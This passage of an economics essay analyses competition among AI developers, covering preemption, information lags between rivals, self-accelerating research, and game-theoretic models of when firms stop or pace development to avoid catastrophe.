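Revenue does not prove that the race can support several firms. A developer may sell access to its models at a loss, using money from investors who expect a much larger prize later. That prize might go to whoever first builds AI that can do most intellectual work, and it could be much harder to share than today's market.

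Sales made before the race ends make preemption less likely. Suppose the final prize is worth 100, and two equally placed firms would each spend 60 to pursue it. If both race, each has an expected prize of 50 and loses 10 on average, while a firm racing alone gains 40, so the room-for-one condition holds. If each firm also earns 20 from the models it sells before the finish, both gain 10 on average and the condition fails.

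### Who stays in while behind

The next table shows five releases from the spring of 2026, with scores from Epoch AI. The last column gives the minimum time since another developer had released a model that scored at least as high.

| Developer and model | Release in 2026 | Score | Points behind the best earlier model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 3.3 | 4 |
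| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 9.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |

These gaps are much larger than the one between the two leaders, and most are too large to be measurement error. All five developers were still training new models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. They may have customers that American firms do not serve, so they may not be competing for quite the same prize.

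Estimates of such gaps depend on how researchers measure them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

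Some developers did leave. In 2024, the start-up Adept gave up its plan to build its own general-purpose models, saying that it would have had to focus much of its attention on raising money. The chatbot maker Character.AI said the same year that it would rely more on other companies' models because so many were now available. A rival's lead may have made it harder for these firms to raise money, but they cited the cost of continuing and the chance to use someone else's model. Neither left because of a small gap.

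The largest developers have also released models that did not take first place. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the better of which ranked second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

### What rivals can see

A rival can buy access to a model and test it only after its developer releases it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Epoch AI's table also lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, without a score.

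Even a released model may be hard to measure. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that refuse some requests or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to choose between measuring what Fable 5 itself could do and what a customer would get.

Developers also publish their own benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that developers may select the results that make a model look best, or train the model to do well on particular tests, so it also uses its own tests and independent rankings. Self-reported results give a rival evidence that a developer has made progress, but they are poor evidence of how much.

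Firms use some models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a May 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, in discussing the gap between what firms have built and what they have deployed. Requiring developers to publish test results at release would not close this gap, because rivals would get the results too late to learn about work in progress.

People who change employers can take some of this information with them. The founders of Character.AI moved to Google, and a co-founder of Adept moved to Amazon. A new employee may know how her former employer's project was going when she left, but she may be obliged to keep it confidential, and her knowledge soon goes out of date.

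Rivals therefore learn about each other late and imperfectly. Their situation is closer to the race with an information lag than to the one in which every firm always knows who is ahead. The lag varies by project, and nobody outside the firms knows how long it usually is.

### What it takes to make up seven weeks

In the 1983 race with an information lag, a follower gives up if its deficit is larger than its extra speed multiplied by the lag. As an illustration, we can treat the median stay at the top, seven weeks, as the deficit and calculate how long the lag would have to be for the follower to stay in the race. The last column shows the same calculation for seven months, the average gap between Chinese and American models.

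| Follower's top speed compared with the leader's ordinary speed | Lag needed to make up seven weeks | Lag needed to make up seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 70 weeks | 70 months |
| 25% faster | 28 weeks | 28 months |
| 50% faster | 14 weeks | 14 months |
| Twice as fast | 7 weeks | 7 months |

If rivals' work stayed hidden for three months, a follower seven weeks behind would need to work slightly more than 50% faster than the leader. A firm that can learn from the leader's published research and released models might manage this, since copying is often quicker than inventing. A follower seven months behind would need to work more than three times as fast, so the rule predicts it would quit.

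The Chinese developers' persistence is not strong evidence against the rule, because the rule assumes a single prize and no uncertainty about the outcome. The illustration is also rough because the length of a stay at the top measures the time between releases, while the rule concerns progress inside the laboratory.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Past changes of lead may be a poor guide to the future as AI systems do more of the research on their successors. The leader has the best AI system for this research, so its advantage might grow without extra effort. If so, leads would become harder to reverse, and the race would come closer to meeting the conditions for epsilon-preemption.

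The gap in capability would probably grow if progress sped up. Suppose two firms follow the same path seven weeks apart. At 14 points a year, the leader is about 2 points ahead. If progress becomes twice as fast for both, the leader is almost 4 points ahead, but the follower is still only seven weeks behind.

Whether it can catch up depends on what the faster progress depends on. Let *x* be a firm's capability and *e* its research effort, and suppose that progress is faster for a more capable firm:

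d*x*/d*t* = *e* *f*(*x*)

where *f* rises with *x*. We can measure progress instead by the total effort needed to reach a given capability, *z* = ∫ d*x*/*f*(*x*). Then *z* grows at the rate *e*, whatever the shape of *f*. A follower that makes 25% more effort than the leader makes up seven weeks in 28 weeks, just as it would if AI did not help with research at all.

The objection is still partly right, because faster progress brings the finish closer and the follower may not have 28 weeks. The equation also assumes the two firms can make the same effort. If a lead attracts more investment and computing power, the leader's effort rises too, and the follower may fall further behind in time as well as in capability. But if the leader sells access to its best model, the follower can use it for its own research and advance faster than the equation implies.

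Very fast progress could also prevent preemption. If the leader finishes before its rival learns that it is behind, the rival keeps spending until the race ends. The leader still wins, but its lead doesn't reduce what either developer spends.

Public data do not yet show leads becoming permanent. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise on its index since September 2024 as linear, and the leader changed repeatedly during that time. This evidence is limited because the index covers mainly public models, and linear growth on its scale need not mean that research is advancing at a constant pace.

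### When do both firms stop?

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about firms whose research puts all of them at risk. Self-improving AI also appears in this work, as an example of a disaster that might follow once technology passes an unknown threshold. Fudenberg and Koh study when both firms stop or slow down, whereas the 1983 paper is about when the follower quits and leaves the prize to the leader.

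Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology at the same fixed pace, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end all profits. The disaster's hazard rate, λ(*t*), depends on how long the more advanced firm has been developing. Once both firms stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

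Research costs nothing in this model and there is no finish line, so the room-for-one condition does not arise. A trailing firm still earns a profit and has no reason to quit just because it is behind.

The main threshold, τ^R, is the first date at which a firm would want to stop if it believed that its rival's technology would stay where it is:

∂ log π(*t*, *t*)/∂*t*_own ≤ λ(*t*)

Here π is the firm's profit, and the left-hand side is the rate at which profit grows as the firm develops its own technology. Suppose this rate is 30% a year, and a rival's development lowers the firm's profit at a rate of 25% a year. If the hazard rate starts at 2% a year and doubles every year, it reaches 30% after 3.9 years, which is τ^R.

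Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the technology beyond τ^R. A firm left alone at τ^R would stop, because the risk of continuing is at least as great as the gain. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

Both firms would do better to stop before this limit. When they advance together, each firm's profit grows at only 5% a year, so if they could commit to a common date, they would stop after 1.3 years, when the hazard rate reaches 5%. Without commitment, neither wants to stop that early, because a rival left alone would continue for another 2.6 years. Perfect visibility therefore prevents an endless race, but the firms still go much further than they would jointly choose.

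In this example, a monopolist would also stop after 3.9 years, so rivalry does not push the technology past the monopoly level. Rivalry can do so when firms compete for market share. With one set of values from the paper, a monopolist would stop after 1.9 years and τ^R is about 3.5 years. Fudenberg and Koh show that the final technology level is always between the levels reached at these two dates. The firms either stop together at τ^R or stop one after the other before it.

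### Delay and distrust

The second half of *Racing to Ruin* removes the assumption that firms see each other stop. Instead, a firm learns after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω.

If one firm stops first, its rival now keeps developing until the news arrives, which lowers the first firm's profit and prolongs the risk. Suppose the hazard rate is already 50% a year, so that τ^R has passed, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. The other figures are unchanged.

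| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.8 |
| The firm stops and its rival never finds out | 1.2 |

If news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, each firm does best to keep racing if it expects its rival to. Racing until the disaster is then an equilibrium, although stopping together is one too. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they may wait a while before stopping.

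Fudenberg and Koh prove that if news arrives fast enough, the technology overshoots τ^R by an amount of order 1/ω on average. In this example, their formula caps the overshoot at about ten weeks if the average delay is a week, and about nine days if the average delay is a day. A firm gains very little by outlasting a rival that will soon find out, while every extra week of joint racing is dangerous for both.

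Doubts about the rival's rationality can be more harmful than delay. Suppose each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes four years on average in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below 15%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and the disaster is certain.
- Between 15% and 32%, rational firms may either stop at once or never stop.
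- Above 32%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this is limited. It is at most 22% if each thinks its rival is 50% likely to be rational, and at most 1.4% if the figure is 80%.

This example requires fairly little trust because the disaster is so likely. A firm that expects the disaster within a few years has little to lose by stopping first.

A modest improvement in monitoring could do harm between firms that trust each other very little. If each firm thinks its rival is 17% likely to be rational, both can stop at once when news that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive. When the delay falls below about three years, this agreement breaks down, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 1.6 years.

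These results assume that stopping is permanent and ends the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, threats to resume might sustain races beyond τ^R or persuade firms to stop earlier. If existing technology stays dangerous after development ends, stopping only prevents the risk from increasing, so a severe but constant hazard gives firms no reason to stop.

### Pacing instead of stopping

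*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and resume. Each firm chooses any speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race if they both work at full speed, and they pace if they advance together at speed *g*.

Racing has two different advantages over pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow faster, but each is held back by the other's progress. If only one races, it also gains on its rival. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. For a constant hazard rate λ, the possible equilibria are

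- racing only, if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β)
- either racing or pacing, if λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α
- pacing, with racing at all times ruled out, if λ > (1 − *g*)α

With α at 30%, β at 25%, and safety research at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 2.5% and 15% a year. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm, and racing is worth 10. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race regardless, both race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less speed. Raising *g* from one-half to three-quarters halves both boundaries.

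In the pacing equilibrium, the follower works at full speed, and the leader may pause until the follower catches up. This reverses the pattern in epsilon-preemption, where the follower quits and the leader relaxes. The follower adds nothing to the risk while it is behind, and once the firms are level, they can pace together.

The paper then adds a fixed lag, *L*, between when a firm builds a model and when it deploys it, which is when rivals first see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The same product of extra speed and lag determines how much ground a follower can make up in the 1983 race, but here it helps a firm break away from a rival that is keeping to the agreed pace.

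Solving the paper's equations for the example gives the longest lag at which firms can still sustain pacing.

| Hazard rate while capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 3% a year | 6 months |
| 5% a year | 2.6 years |
| 10% a year | 8.9 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any lag |

The lag matters most when the risk is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 3%, firms can sustain pacing if they hide their models for three months, but not if they hide them for nine. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator with access to a firm's internal work could shorten the lag, and names METR as an example.

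Slow observation keeps firms racing in both the 1983 model and the 2026 papers, but for different reasons. In the 1983 model, a follower stays in because it might catch up before the leader notices. In the 2026 papers, a firm keeps going because its rival would be slow to respond if it stopped, or slow to notice if it raced.

### Should rivals know where they stand?

If AI developers are in a race that only one of them can win, secrecy probably makes it more wasteful, because followers keep paying for research they would abandon if they knew how far behind they were. If leads were visible in such a race, followers would save money, and the leader might spend more time on safety because it would no longer fear a rival close behind.

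But visibility could also speed up the race. In the 1983 model with an information lag, firms race at full speed when they know they are level, and Kassab and Xie's level players also worked the hardest. The leading AI developers look nearly level on public benchmarks. If better information confirmed that their internal models were equally close, they might lose any hope of having time to be careful.

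*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an AI safety paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, also finds this danger. In its model, teams can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and the risk of disaster rises as they learn more about one another's capabilities. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so the model omits the main benefit of monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh, which is that firms can respond when a rival slows down.

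Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) study a similar choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that rivals have less reason to take risks if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and more reason if they discover that they are close.

The disagreement is partly about what rivals should be able to see. Preemption requires a follower to know how far ahead the leader is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm only has to learn that its rival has stopped, not when. An evaluator inside a laboratory could therefore confirm that the firm had stopped without publishing its latest test scores. This would give rivals a reason to stop without revealing exactly how close the race had been.
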